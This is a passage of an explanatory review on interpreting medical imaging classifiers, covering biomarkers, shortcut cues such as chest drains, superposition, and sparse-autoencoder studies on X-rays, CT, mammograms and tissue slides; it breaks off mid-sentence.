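# Interpretability of medical imaging classifiers: linking internal components to biomarkers and detecting shortcuts

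## Background: classifiers, biomarkers, shortcuts and internal components

A medical imaging classifier is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts X-rays, scans or photographs of tissue slides into categories such as "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung". Developers show the network thousands of images with known diagnoses, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the diagnoses. The classifier can be very accurate, but a radiologist learns nothing from inspecting its weights. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, define interpretability broadly as any attempt to explain a network's decisions in terms its users can understand. They want such explanations partly to expose faulty decision processes, and partly because an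 explanation might point to signs of disease that people have overlooked.

### One chest X-ray through two kinds of network

Chest X-rays are commonly shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network receives each one as a grid of about 50,000 brightness values.

A convolutional network, the older design, begins by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a bright diagonal edge, so the sums form a map of where that pattern occurs. Each filter's map is called a channel, and each number in it is the activation of one neuron. The next layer slides its own filters over all of these maps and so responds to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to larger and more complicated shapes. ResNet-50,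 a widely used convolutional network, stacks 16 blocks of such layers. After the last block it averages each channel over the whole image, leaving one number per channel, or 2,048 in the standard version. This list of numbers is the embedding, the network's representation of the X-ray.

One step remains. A final linear layer multiplies each number in the embedding z by a weight and adds up the results:

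score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

A squashing function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which computes its embedding differently. It cuts the same X-ray into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixels into a list of 768 numbers (in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three versions), and the network adds a second learned list that marks the patch's position. The network also includes one more list alongside these 196, called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. This token collects information from the patches as it passes through the network, and its final state is the embedding that goes to the linear layer.

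Attention heads gather information from across the tokens. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. For every token, a head computes weights over all the tokens that add up to one, mixes transformed copies of their contents in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the token. If a head spread the summary token's attention evenly over the patches, each patch would get a weight of about 0.005, so a head that concentrates on one patch is easy to spot. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, checked all 144 heads for this concentration on chest X-rays. Between the attention steps, a small network of ordinary neurons processes each token separately.

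An early neuron in a convolutional network covers only a small neighbourhood of the image, whereas a head in the first layer of a transformer can already connect the lung with a label in the corner. The transformer also has to learn from scratch which patches are adjacent, which takes data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on mid-sized collections such as ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, but caught up when trained on 14 to 300 million. Medical collections are far smaller. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses two public sets of 112,120 and 160,861 chest X-rays. Medical researchers therefore often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, and reuse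 its embeddings, sometimes training only the final linear layer.

A component is a part of the network that one can study on its own, such as a neuron, channel, attention head or direction. An embedding of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction v in that space is a list of 768 weights, and an image's reading along it is the sum v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …, where z is the image's embedding. A single entry of the embedding is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. The final linear layer is also a direction, the one along which the classifier's score rises. Testing whether an embedding contains a sign of disease often means testing whether any direction separates images that show the sign from those that do not. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on embeddings. Pedersen and colleagues trained 17 probes on the ResNet-50 inside MedCLIP, a model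 built from chest X-rays and medical reports, with one probe after each of the 16 blocks and one on the final embedding.

### Biomarkers, established and candidate

*BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, gives the standard definition of a biomarker: a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, of disease, or of the response to a treatment or other exposure. Biomarkers can be molecules or features of tissue or X-ray images. How a patient feels, functions or survives is an outcome, not a biomarker, though a biomarker may help predict it.

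A simple example in radiology is the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart's shadow on a chest X-ray divided by the width of the chest. *Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection* gives 0.42 to 0.50 as the normal range in adults. A higher value usually means an enlarged heart, but fluid around the heart can produce the same shadow, and portable X-ray machines can magnify it, as *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* points out.

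Breast density, a biomarker in mammography, is the amount of glandular and fibrous tissue relative to fat. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and hides tumours on the image. Radiologists grade density by eye in four categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. According to the FDA's *Understanding Breast Density*, the category appears in the report to the doctor. *Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning* notes that radiologists often disagree about the grade.

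Pathologists examine tissue slides for tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, immune cells that have moved into a tumour. They estimate the percentage of the supporting tissue around the cancer cells that is occupied by these lymphocytes. *Advances and challenges in biomarker guided management of triple-negative breast cancer* reports that international guidelines recommend assessing this percentage routinely. Researchers commonly classify tumours below 10% as low and those at 60% or above as high, but nobody has validated a cut-off for choosing treatment.

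That last example falls between an established biomarker and a candidate. O'Connor, Aboagye and colleagues (2016), in *Imaging biomarker roadmap for cancer studies*, describe two gaps that a candidate has to cross. Once it crosses the first, it is reliable enough to test medical hypotheses in research, and after the second it can guide decisions about patients. They counted roughly 10,000 studies between 2004 and 2014 that reported new or established imaging biomarkers, but found that surprisingly few biomarkers of any kind guide clinical decisions. *Imaging Biomarkers in Radiotherapy*, published later, still describes most studies as retrospective, small and confined to one hospital. Some candidates now come from neural networks. *Biomarkers for Cancer Immunotherapy* describes a tool called MSIntuit that predicts from an ordinary slide whether a tumour has microsatellite instability, a genetic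 trait that normally takes a separate test to detect. Its developers' claim has held up in a blinded, independent group of patients, and using the tool as a first screen could reduce the number of molecular tests.

A claim about a network's internal components is easier to check when it involves a known biomarker. If a component seems to track the cardiothoracic ratio, researchers can test this by measuring the ratio on the X-rays. If a component tracks a pattern that isn't a known biomarker, the pattern may be a new candidate biomarker or an artifact of how one hospital takes its images.

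### Shortcuts, confounders and test scores

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease.

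Many shortcuts exist because of a confounder, a variable that influences both the disease label and something else in the picture. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) represents this as a graph with arrows from the confounder to the disease and to a second attribute, both of which appear in the image. The classifier takes the shortcut when it infers the disease from the attribute. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Here the hospital was the confounder and the token was the shortcut. The chest drain is instead a consequence of the diagnosis, but it is just as useful to the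 classifier.

*Source Matters* (2024) proposes a taxonomy that broadly separates confounders that come from the patient, such as sex or anatomy, from those that come from the surroundings, such as a tag on the film or the noise of a particular scanner. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds surgical ink on photographs of skin and the letters that mark left and right on X-rays, and warns that networks also exploit cues people cannot see. The same problem affects tissue slides, where *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the medical centre substantially influenced every model it tested.

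Ordinary test scores can look excellent despite all this. A classifier outputs a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. For classifiers of digital tissue slides, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* cites a pooled sensitivity of 96.3% and specificity of 93.3%, but notes that nearly every study behind these figures had a high or unclear risk of bias.

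AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is more useful than plain accuracy when a disease is rare. In one test set used by Pedersen and colleagues, only 82 of 21,770 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 99.6% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5. Their probe reached 0.875. A classifier with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on that set, it would find 74 of the 82 cases and raise about 2,170 false alarms. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so the probabilities can be badly off even when AUROC is good, as they were for this probe.

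A classifier can have a high AUROC and still rely on a shortcut. Developers usually test on a random part of their data, where a cue that predicts the label in training works just as well. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that shortcuts can be distinguished from the intended solution only by testing on data that differ systematically from the training set. In medicine, this usually means an external test, on patients from hospitals or scanners absent from training. The pneumonia classifier did surprisingly badly on one. But an external test catches only shortcuts that stop working at the new hospital, so a classifier that relies on chest drains could still pass, because other hospitals use them too.

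### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons respond to only one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming code. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to list what a classifier has learned by inspecting its neurons one at a time.

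The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by a team at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but when each feature occurs rarely, the network can learn to represent all five as directions 72 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

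This arrangement makes the features interfere with one another. If one feature is present with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours (the cosine of 72 degrees), and −0.81 along the remaining two. The network sets negative numbers to zero, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s as well, so only the present feature's reading stays above zero. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, each reads 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if such features rarely occur together. Neither neuron represents a single feature, because even if the first neuron lies exactly along one of the five directions, it also responds to the other four, positively or negatively.

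A space with hundreds of dimensions has much more room for features because it contains a great many directions that are almost at right angles, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains. Superposition is distinct from polysemanticity, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out. Two features in two dimensions need no superposition, but if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons respond to both features. Some features may not be single directions, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

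*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition. Many signs of disease in clinical images are rare, so one would expect them to share neurons with unrelated content, possibly including shortcuts. This inference is drawn from small networks on synthetic data and would need to be checked in a clinical classifier.

### Mechanisms, heatmaps and three views

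Mechanistic interpretability aims to break a network into components that people can understand and to work out how they produce the output. Heatmaps, which show the image regions that most influenced an output, are more familiar in medicine. They have exposed shortcuts; *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which they highlighted the left and right markers on chest X-rays. But a heatmap gives only a location, so one that highlights the top of a collapsed lung does not show whether the classifier responded to the lung's edge or to the tip of a drain lying across it. It also does not identify which component is responsible, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that anyone who wants to repair the network has to know this.

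Finding a component that responds to the drain would not show that the diagnosis depends on the drain either, because a network can encode information without relying on it. A network encodes information if the information is present inside it, and relies on it if the output depends on it. In the final linear layer, shifting an embedding by an amount t along a direction v changes the score by t times the sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where w is the layer's weight vector. If v is at right angles to w, that sum is zero, so the reading along v can change by any amount without affecting the diagnosis. There is no such simple formula for components deeper in the network, so researchers use ablation, which means switching a component off and measuring how the output changes.

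Researchers have studied these classifiers in three ways. The first is to decompose the network without labels and then interpret the parts. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The second is to start from concepts that clinicians already use, such as bone spurs or calcifications, and either look for them in the network or build the network around them. The third is to test the classifier without examining its internal components, for example on real X-rays edited by a program such as *RoentMod* (2025).

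Much of the disagreement between them is about whether a component that rises and falls with a biomarker represents the biomarker or something that merely accompanies it, and whether the classifier uses that component. The case for decomposing a network without labels depends heavily on whether this can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, since testing the classifier from the outside may take less work when the shortcut is already suspected. It is also unclear whether removing the component behind a shortcut repairs the classifier. Most of these methods were developed on language models and photographs of everyday objects, so it is an open question which of them will work on X-rays or tissue slides.

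## First view: decompose the network without labels

A probe can only detect something that a person has already thought of and labelled. If a classifier has learned a sign of disease that no radiologist has described, or a shortcut that nobody suspects, there are no labelled examples to train a probe on. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* that most interpretability methods have this limit. They propose first using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract the features the network has learned, then working out what each one means.

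Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend a narrower version of this claim. They accept that SAEs have done poorly at detecting concepts chosen in advance. In one comparison on 113 text tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on a language model's embeddings. They find this unsurprising because a reconstruction of an embedding cannot contain more information than the original. So for a known biomarker such as the cardiothoracic ratio, a probe is probably the better tool. An SAE is useful when nobody can specify the concept, because it provides a list of features to search. Radiologists know what a chest drain looks like, for example, but may not know that a classifier responds to it. Peng and colleagues suggest looking for such spurious correlations in health models, although their positive examples come from text.

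Beattie and colleagues tested the idea on 24,800 photographs of *Heliconius* butterflies, a group in which different species have evolved to look almost identical. They ranked SAE features by how well each one separated two lookalike subspecies. The score is equivalent to 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|, so a feature with an AUROC of 0.9 or 0.1 scores 0.8. In all three pairs, the top feature matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing, as did 60% to 100% of the top five features. One of the highest-ranked photographs had the wrong species label. The ranking used species labels but no labels for wing traits. A hospital that has diagnoses but no list of shortcuts is in roughly the same position. However, a co-author judged the matches, and every trait was already known. Beattie and colleagues leave finding new traits to future work.

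### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE converts an embedding x into a longer list of numbers z, called the code, and then tries to rebuild x from that code. The first half is the encoder:

z = ReLU(W x + b)

Each row of the matrix W is a direction. The encoder takes the embedding's reading along every direction and adds an offset from b, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. The number zᵢ is the activation of SAE feature i. The second half, the decoder, has one dictionary vector dᵢ for each feature and adds these vectors up in proportion to the activations:

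x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Here c is a fixed offset. If only 20 activations are above zero, the SAE has described the image with 20 entries from its dictionary. Training adjusts W, b, c and the dictionary vectors to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations. A larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Neither term uses a diagnosis or any other label.

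*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalising the number of active features would be more direct but would give the training procedure no guidance, because a tiny change to the weights almost never changes that number. It also explains that researchers usually fix the length of each dictionary vector at 1 because the SAE could otherwise halve every activation and double every dictionary vector, which would halve the penalty without switching off any features.

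The L1 penalty also makes the remaining activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose the embedding is exactly 2d, for one dictionary vector d, and the offset is zero. The activation that minimises (2 − z)² + λz is 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the optimal activation is 1.8 instead of 2. A gated SAE avoids shrinkage by computing whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and penalising only the first computation.

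### A worked example

Take three dictionary vectors that share two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

For simplicity, assume the encoder has no offsets and its matrix is the transpose of the decoder's, so both use the same three vectors. Suppose d₁ stands for a collapsed lung and d₃ for a chest drain.

An X-ray that shows only a drain, with strength 2, has the embedding 2d₃ = (−1, −1.732). Its readings along the three directions are −1, −1 and 2. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which gives the correct code (0, 0, 2), and the decoder rebuilds the embedding exactly.

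An X-ray with a collapsed lung of strength 2 and a drain of strength 1 has the embedding 2d₁ + d₃ = (1.5, −0.866). The readings are 1.5, −1.5 and 0, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The SAE understates the collapsed lung by a quarter and misses the drain, because the lung's vector points partly away from the drain's and cancels the drain's reading. Giving the encoder its own weights can fix this pair. But the three dictionary vectors add to zero, so no single set of weights can read the drain correctly alongside both of the other features.

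The correct code for this X-ray would be (2, 0, 1). The code (3, 1, 2) rebuilds the embedding equally well, again because the three vectors cancel out, so the first is preferred only because its sparsity penalty is lower. Barez and colleagues note that even if the network has true features, an SAE is not guaranteed to recover them when dictionary vectors overlap this much. The method works best when few features are active at once and their directions are nearly at right angles.

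Collapsed lungs and chest drains often occur together, and the training loss can be lower when one feature represents both. Suppose the dictionary gains a fourth vector, (0.866, −0.5), which points along the second X-ray's embedding. A single activation of 1.73 then reproduces that embedding perfectly, with a penalty of 1.73 instead of the correct code's 3. Training therefore favors a single feature for "collapsed lung with drain". Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature composition; their example is a "red triangle" feature that replaces separate features for red and for triangle. Merging features this way defeats the purpose of looking for shortcuts, which is to separate the disease from the cue that accompanies it.

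### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

A TopK SAE drops the L1 penalty, keeps the k largest activations for each image and sets the rest to zero. This avoids shrinkage and lets researchers choose the sparsity directly. But it uses the same number of features for every image, from a crowded abdominal slice to a nearly empty one.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which relaxes this constraint by letting the number of active features vary between images. With a batch of 100 images and k = 20, it keeps the 2,000 largest activations in the whole batch, so one image might have 35 active features and another 5. In the paper's test on a language model, some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so that a patient's code doesn't depend on which other patients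 are processed at the same time.

In both variants, a larger dictionary can hold more concepts, but the pressure for sparsity also encourages the SAE to break general features into narrow ones. In one of the small language models that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues studied, an SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" because a separate feature did. This is called absorption. In a medical SAE, a feature for fluid around the lungs might similarly not respond to large left-sided effusions because a narrower feature covers them. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss those patients.

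Matryoshka SAEs deal with this by training nested dictionaries together. With dictionary sizes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192, the first 128 features must reconstruct the embedding as well as they can on their own, as must the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 8,192. The loss is the sum of the four reconstruction errors. Because the early features cannot rely on later, narrower ones to fill gaps, they tend to stay general. The drawback is slightly worse reconstruction overall.

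Some problems remain in every variant. According to Barez and colleagues, 10% to 50% of the dictionary may never activate in a poorly tuned SAE. Retraining from a different random start can also produce a substantially different dictionary.

### General embeddings and trained classifiers

Medical researchers have applied these tools to foundation models and to networks already trained to make a diagnosis. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024), work on MedSAE by Renzulli and colleagues, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) each decomposed the embedding of a foundation model. No diagnosis depends on such an embedding until somebody adds a classifier. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) and *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) decomposed diagnostic networks.

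| Study | Network | Images | Type | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Rad-DINO, general | Chest X-rays | Gated SAE | 49,152 |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedCLIP, general | Chest X-rays | ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 8,192 |
| Wesp and colleagues | BiomedParse and DINOv3, general | CT and MRI slices | Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK | 8,192 in the selected version |
| Nakka | Mammo-CLIP, fine-tuned to detect suspicious calcification | Mammograms | ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 16,384 |
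| Tang and colleagues | Classifier built on BiomedCLIP | Chest X-rays | TopK transcoders | 15,000 in each of 100 |

As with any direction in an embedding, a feature's effect on the score depends on the weights of a particular classifier's final linear layer. Without those weights, the SAE shows only which features a classifier could use.

### Naming the features

A trained SAE produces thousands of features that are numbered but not named. A radiologist could name each one by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, but doing this for 49,152 features would take far too long, so researchers usually use a language model instead.

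Abdulaal and colleagues did this in October 2024, in an early application of SAEs to medical images. For each feature, they collected the radiologists' reports for the X-rays that activated it most, and asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet what the reports had in common. For a new X-ray, Claude combined the descriptions of the features active in it into a draft report. The drafts scored 34.3 out of 100 on an automatic measure that penalises both missed findings and false alarms across 14 common findings. CheXagent, an existing report-writing model, scored 22.5, and the best specialised system at the time scored 41.6. One radiologist also checked 165 sentences from 30 reports and found about half as many significant errors in the SAE-based drafts as in those from the other methods.

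Naming features from reports risks mislabeling shortcuts as disease. If a feature responds to chest drains, most reports for the X-rays that activate it will mention a collapsed lung, and the language model may well name the feature after the collapsed lung instead of the drain. Abdulaal and colleagues had a partial check for this. They trained an image generator to draw an X-ray from an embedding, then changed one SAE feature and generated a new image. Turning up the "pacemaker" feature added a pacemaker, and turning up the "cardiomegaly" feature enlarged the heart. This check would probably reveal a wrong name, but they illustrated it with only these two features.

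Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical model that processes both images and text, to name features from the images themselves. To test each name, they gave it to MedGemma with an equal mix of X-rays that did and did not activate the feature, and asked it to pick out the ones that matched. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The SAE features yielded 21 distinct names with an accuracy above 70%, and accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the names among the features. Individual numbers in the original embedding yielded only 2 such names. This comparison favors the SAE because it had 8,192 features, while the embedding had only 512 numbers, but the SAE's scores also tended to be higher overall.

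The names support the worry about composition. One feature's name combines a collapsed right lung with air under the skin and several lines or tubes, and another combines a cardiac device with fluid in the lungs. Both passed the test, with accuracies of 73% and 72%. But a feature that responded only to the tubes could also pass if the test images of collapsed lungs usually showed tubes. Five of the 21 names describe fluid around the lungs, each with a particular side or complication. This is what one would expect if a general feature had split, though a radiologist would also want to distinguish left from right.

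A second measure in the same study used no language model. Renzulli and colleagues correlated every SAE feature with 14 diagnostic labels and calculated the entropy of the correlations, which is low when a feature correlates with one label and high when it correlates with many. The average entropy was 2.25 for SAE features and 2.38 for the original embedding, equivalent to correlating equally with 4.8 and 5.2 labels respectively. The SAE features are more selective, but most are still far from matching one label each. This must be partly because findings such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur in the same patient.

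### Anatomy in CT and MRI

Wesp and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They used data from three of the ten institutions only for testing. They studied two foundation models, BiomedParse, which specialises in biomedical images, and DINOv3, which is general-purpose. They trained SAEs with the same 32 settings on each model and on an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

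The reconstructions explained up to 94.1% of the variance (R²) in BiomedParse's embeddings and up to 84.1% in DINOv3's. The copy with random weights reached 91.5%, so a good reconstruction proves little on its own. When Wesp and colleagues used the SAE features to recognise anatomy, the random copy's AUROC was 0.606 to 0.651. The full embeddings of the trained models reached 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3.

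They then kept only ten of the 8,192 SAE features, which recovered 87.8% of the full embedding's AUROC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages overstate how much was recovered, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. For BiomedParse, 87.8% of 0.907 is about 0.80, or roughly 73% of the embedding's advantage over guessing. The equivalent figure for DINOv3 is about 61%, so ten features still keep most of the advantage in both models.

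The Matryoshka design seems to have worked as intended. In the selected BiomedParse version, a typical feature in the first 128 was active on about 40,000 slices, compared with about 1,200 for one in the last and largest group. To measure whether a feature had a single meaning, Wesp and colleagues took the ten slices that activated it most and scored them higher the more consistently they showed the same organs and the fewer organs they showed. The DINOv3 features scored from 0.356 to 0.714 depending on the settings, and the BiomedParse features from 0.036 to 0.394. Features from random weights scored 0.038 to 0.202, so the worst BiomedParse settings were no better than an untrained network. The model without a biomedical focus came out ahead, which is somewhat surprising. Wesp and colleagues suggest that the richness of a model's representation matters more than whether its training images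 came from medicine.

The naming test used the 100 features with the highest scores in each model. MedGemma described each feature based on five slices that strongly activated it and information such as the scan type, the organs in view and the patient's age. A separate run of MedGemma then received the same slices with five descriptions, one of that feature and four of other features, and ranked the descriptions. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 of 100 expected by chance.

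This is a fairly easy test. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so the judge may often have had to choose between, say, a brain MRI and a pelvic CT. The judge also saw only slices that had helped to produce the feature's name, and a name can fit those slices well even if the feature does not respond to most other images that match it. A retrieval example gives some idea of how good the names were in practice. When the query was an abdominal CT of an elderly patient, the system based on DINOv3 returned abdominal CT slices but did not capture the patient's age, while the one based on BiomedParse returned chest slices.

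The dataset also excludes pathological cases, which is a more important limitation for biomarkers. The features describe organs, scan types and viewing planes, so the study is good evidence that SAEs can recover anatomy without labels, but it does not test whether they can recover signs of disease.

### Inside a mammogram classifier

Nakka studied a network trained to detect suspicious calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. The data were about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients. The SAE decomposed the network's final layer separately at each position in the image, so Nakka could map where each feature was active. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered AUROC by less than 2%, so the reconstruction kept most of the information the classifier needed.

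Nakka then ranked the features by their average activation, once for images with calcifications and once for images without. Keeping the top ten from each list and setting the rest of the 16,384 features to zero nearly restored the original AUROC in several cases. Setting more than the top ten to zero made the AUROC fall sharply. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the diagnosis.

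It is less clear whether these few features represent calcifications. Nakka drew a box around each feature's most active area and compared it with the dataset's boxes around the findings, counting a match when the overlap was at least a quarter of the two boxes' combined area. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top calcification feature scored 0.256 and the tenth 0.278, but the second, third and fourth scored no more than 0.007. In the same analysis of a breast mass classifier, the first four features scored about 0.3 and three others scored zero. Judging by eye, Nakka found that the calcification features matched the marked areas well and the mass features only weakly, but the average score was lower for calcifications (about 0.11) than for masses (about 0.17).

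Before fine-tuning, no feature in the networks scored above 0.085. Nakka concludes that fine-tuning teaches the network to connect these features with the right places. That may be true, but the SAE learned its dictionary only from the fine-tuned calcification classifier, and Nakka reused it for the other networks. Some of the difference could be because the dictionary fits those networks less well.

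One of the ten most active calcification features, number 15699, responded to an area of background. It was active on mammograms with and without calcifications, both before and after fine-tuning, and Nakka treats it as evidence that the classifier partly relies on a confounder. This evidence is weak, because a feature that is equally active in both groups shifts every score by about the same amount and so does little to separate the two groups. It could also reach the top ten just by being active all the time, since Nakka ranked features by average activation rather than by the difference between the groups. The ablations switched off whole groups of features, so they do not isolate the effect of this one.

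### Patterns from a chest X-ray classifier

Tang and colleagues argue for decomposing a trained classifier because its features should bear on the diagnosis, leaving fewer irrelevant ones to sort through. Their classifier covers five chest findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and is right 88% of the time on average. They used transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder uses a sparse code to predict a later stage of the network from an earlier one, so its features describe what the network does between the two.

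Tang and colleagues trained 100 transcoders, each from a different random start and on a different 95% of the training images, which produced 1.5 million candidate features. Filtering for consistency, selectivity and clinical relevance left about 5,000. Of these, 1,500 concern the lungs and 800 the heart, but 400 concern medical devices and another 500 are image artifacts. Those last two groups are 900 possible shortcuts in a classifier with respectable accuracy, found without anyone listing them beforehand. Tang and colleagues also built a simplified classifier from these features. It uses only 20 to 50 of them for each diagnosis, so it would be practical to check how many are devices or artifacts.

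The transcoders received the text of the radiologist's report as well as the image, so a pattern may respond to a word in the report rather than to anything visible on the X-ray. When the paper appeared, Tang and colleagues had not yet used a language model to name the patterns or had radiologists check the explanations, though they planned to do both. They reviewed the candidates by hand and gave priority to those that fitted the five diagnoses or a specific part of the anatomy. Such a review would tend to discard unfamiliar kinds of shortcut, which weakens the argument that label-free methods can find what nobody thought to look for.

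## Evidence for the first view: features that track cells, genes and mutations

Tissue slides give researchers more to check an SAE feature against than chest X-rays, which usually come with one report or a short list of diagnoses for the whole image. A laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue, usually stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and scans it at high magnification. The stain turns cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink. The scan can exceed a billion pixels, so software cuts it into thousands of small patches, and a foundation model computes an embedding for each one. A single patient therefore provides thousands of examples, although they resemble one another.

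*Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons to start with tissue. First, a patch shows many things at once, but biology limits what they can be, and many of them are cells that software can count. Second, slides vary in staining and scanning, and a network may learn these batch effects instead of the disease, so there are many shortcuts to look for.

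Researchers can also check SAE features against gene activity. A cell that uses a gene makes RNA copies of it, called transcripts, and different kinds of cell copy different genes. Xenium, a spatial transcriptomics technology, records the position of every transcript it detects on the same tissue section that the laboratory stains. Researchers can then test whether a feature computed from the image alone is active where plasma cells are making their characteristic transcripts.

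### Features that follow cell counts

Le and colleagues at PathAI studied PLUTO, a small vision transformer that represents each patch as an embedding of 384 numbers. They first inspected these numbers individually and found most of them polysemantic. Number 27, for example, was higher for patches with large cells, for those with a purple rather than a red background, and for those with non-elongated cells. They then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 3,072 features on 1.1 million patches.

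They tested the features on 1,932 slides of breast, lung and prostate tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. For each of five cell types, they looked for the feature whose activation correlated best with the number of those cells in a patch. The square of the correlation between two quantities is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other explains.

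| Cell type | Best SAE feature's correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 | 49% |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 | 40% |
| Macrophages | 0.38 | 14% |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 | 14% |
| Fibroblasts | 0.21 | 4% |

The best single number in the original embedding had a correlation of only 0.29 for plasma cells, which explains 8% of the variation. The SAE had eight times as many candidates, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Results for the other cell types are weaker. The correlation for cancer cells was 0.37, which is low for something a pathology model ought to represent well. One possible reason is that cancer cells look different in the breast, lung and prostate, so several narrow features may each track only some of them.

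Le and colleagues also measured whether the plasma cell feature, number 1736, was specific to plasma cells. They took the sizes of its correlations with the five cell types, divided each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₅, and calculated the entropy:

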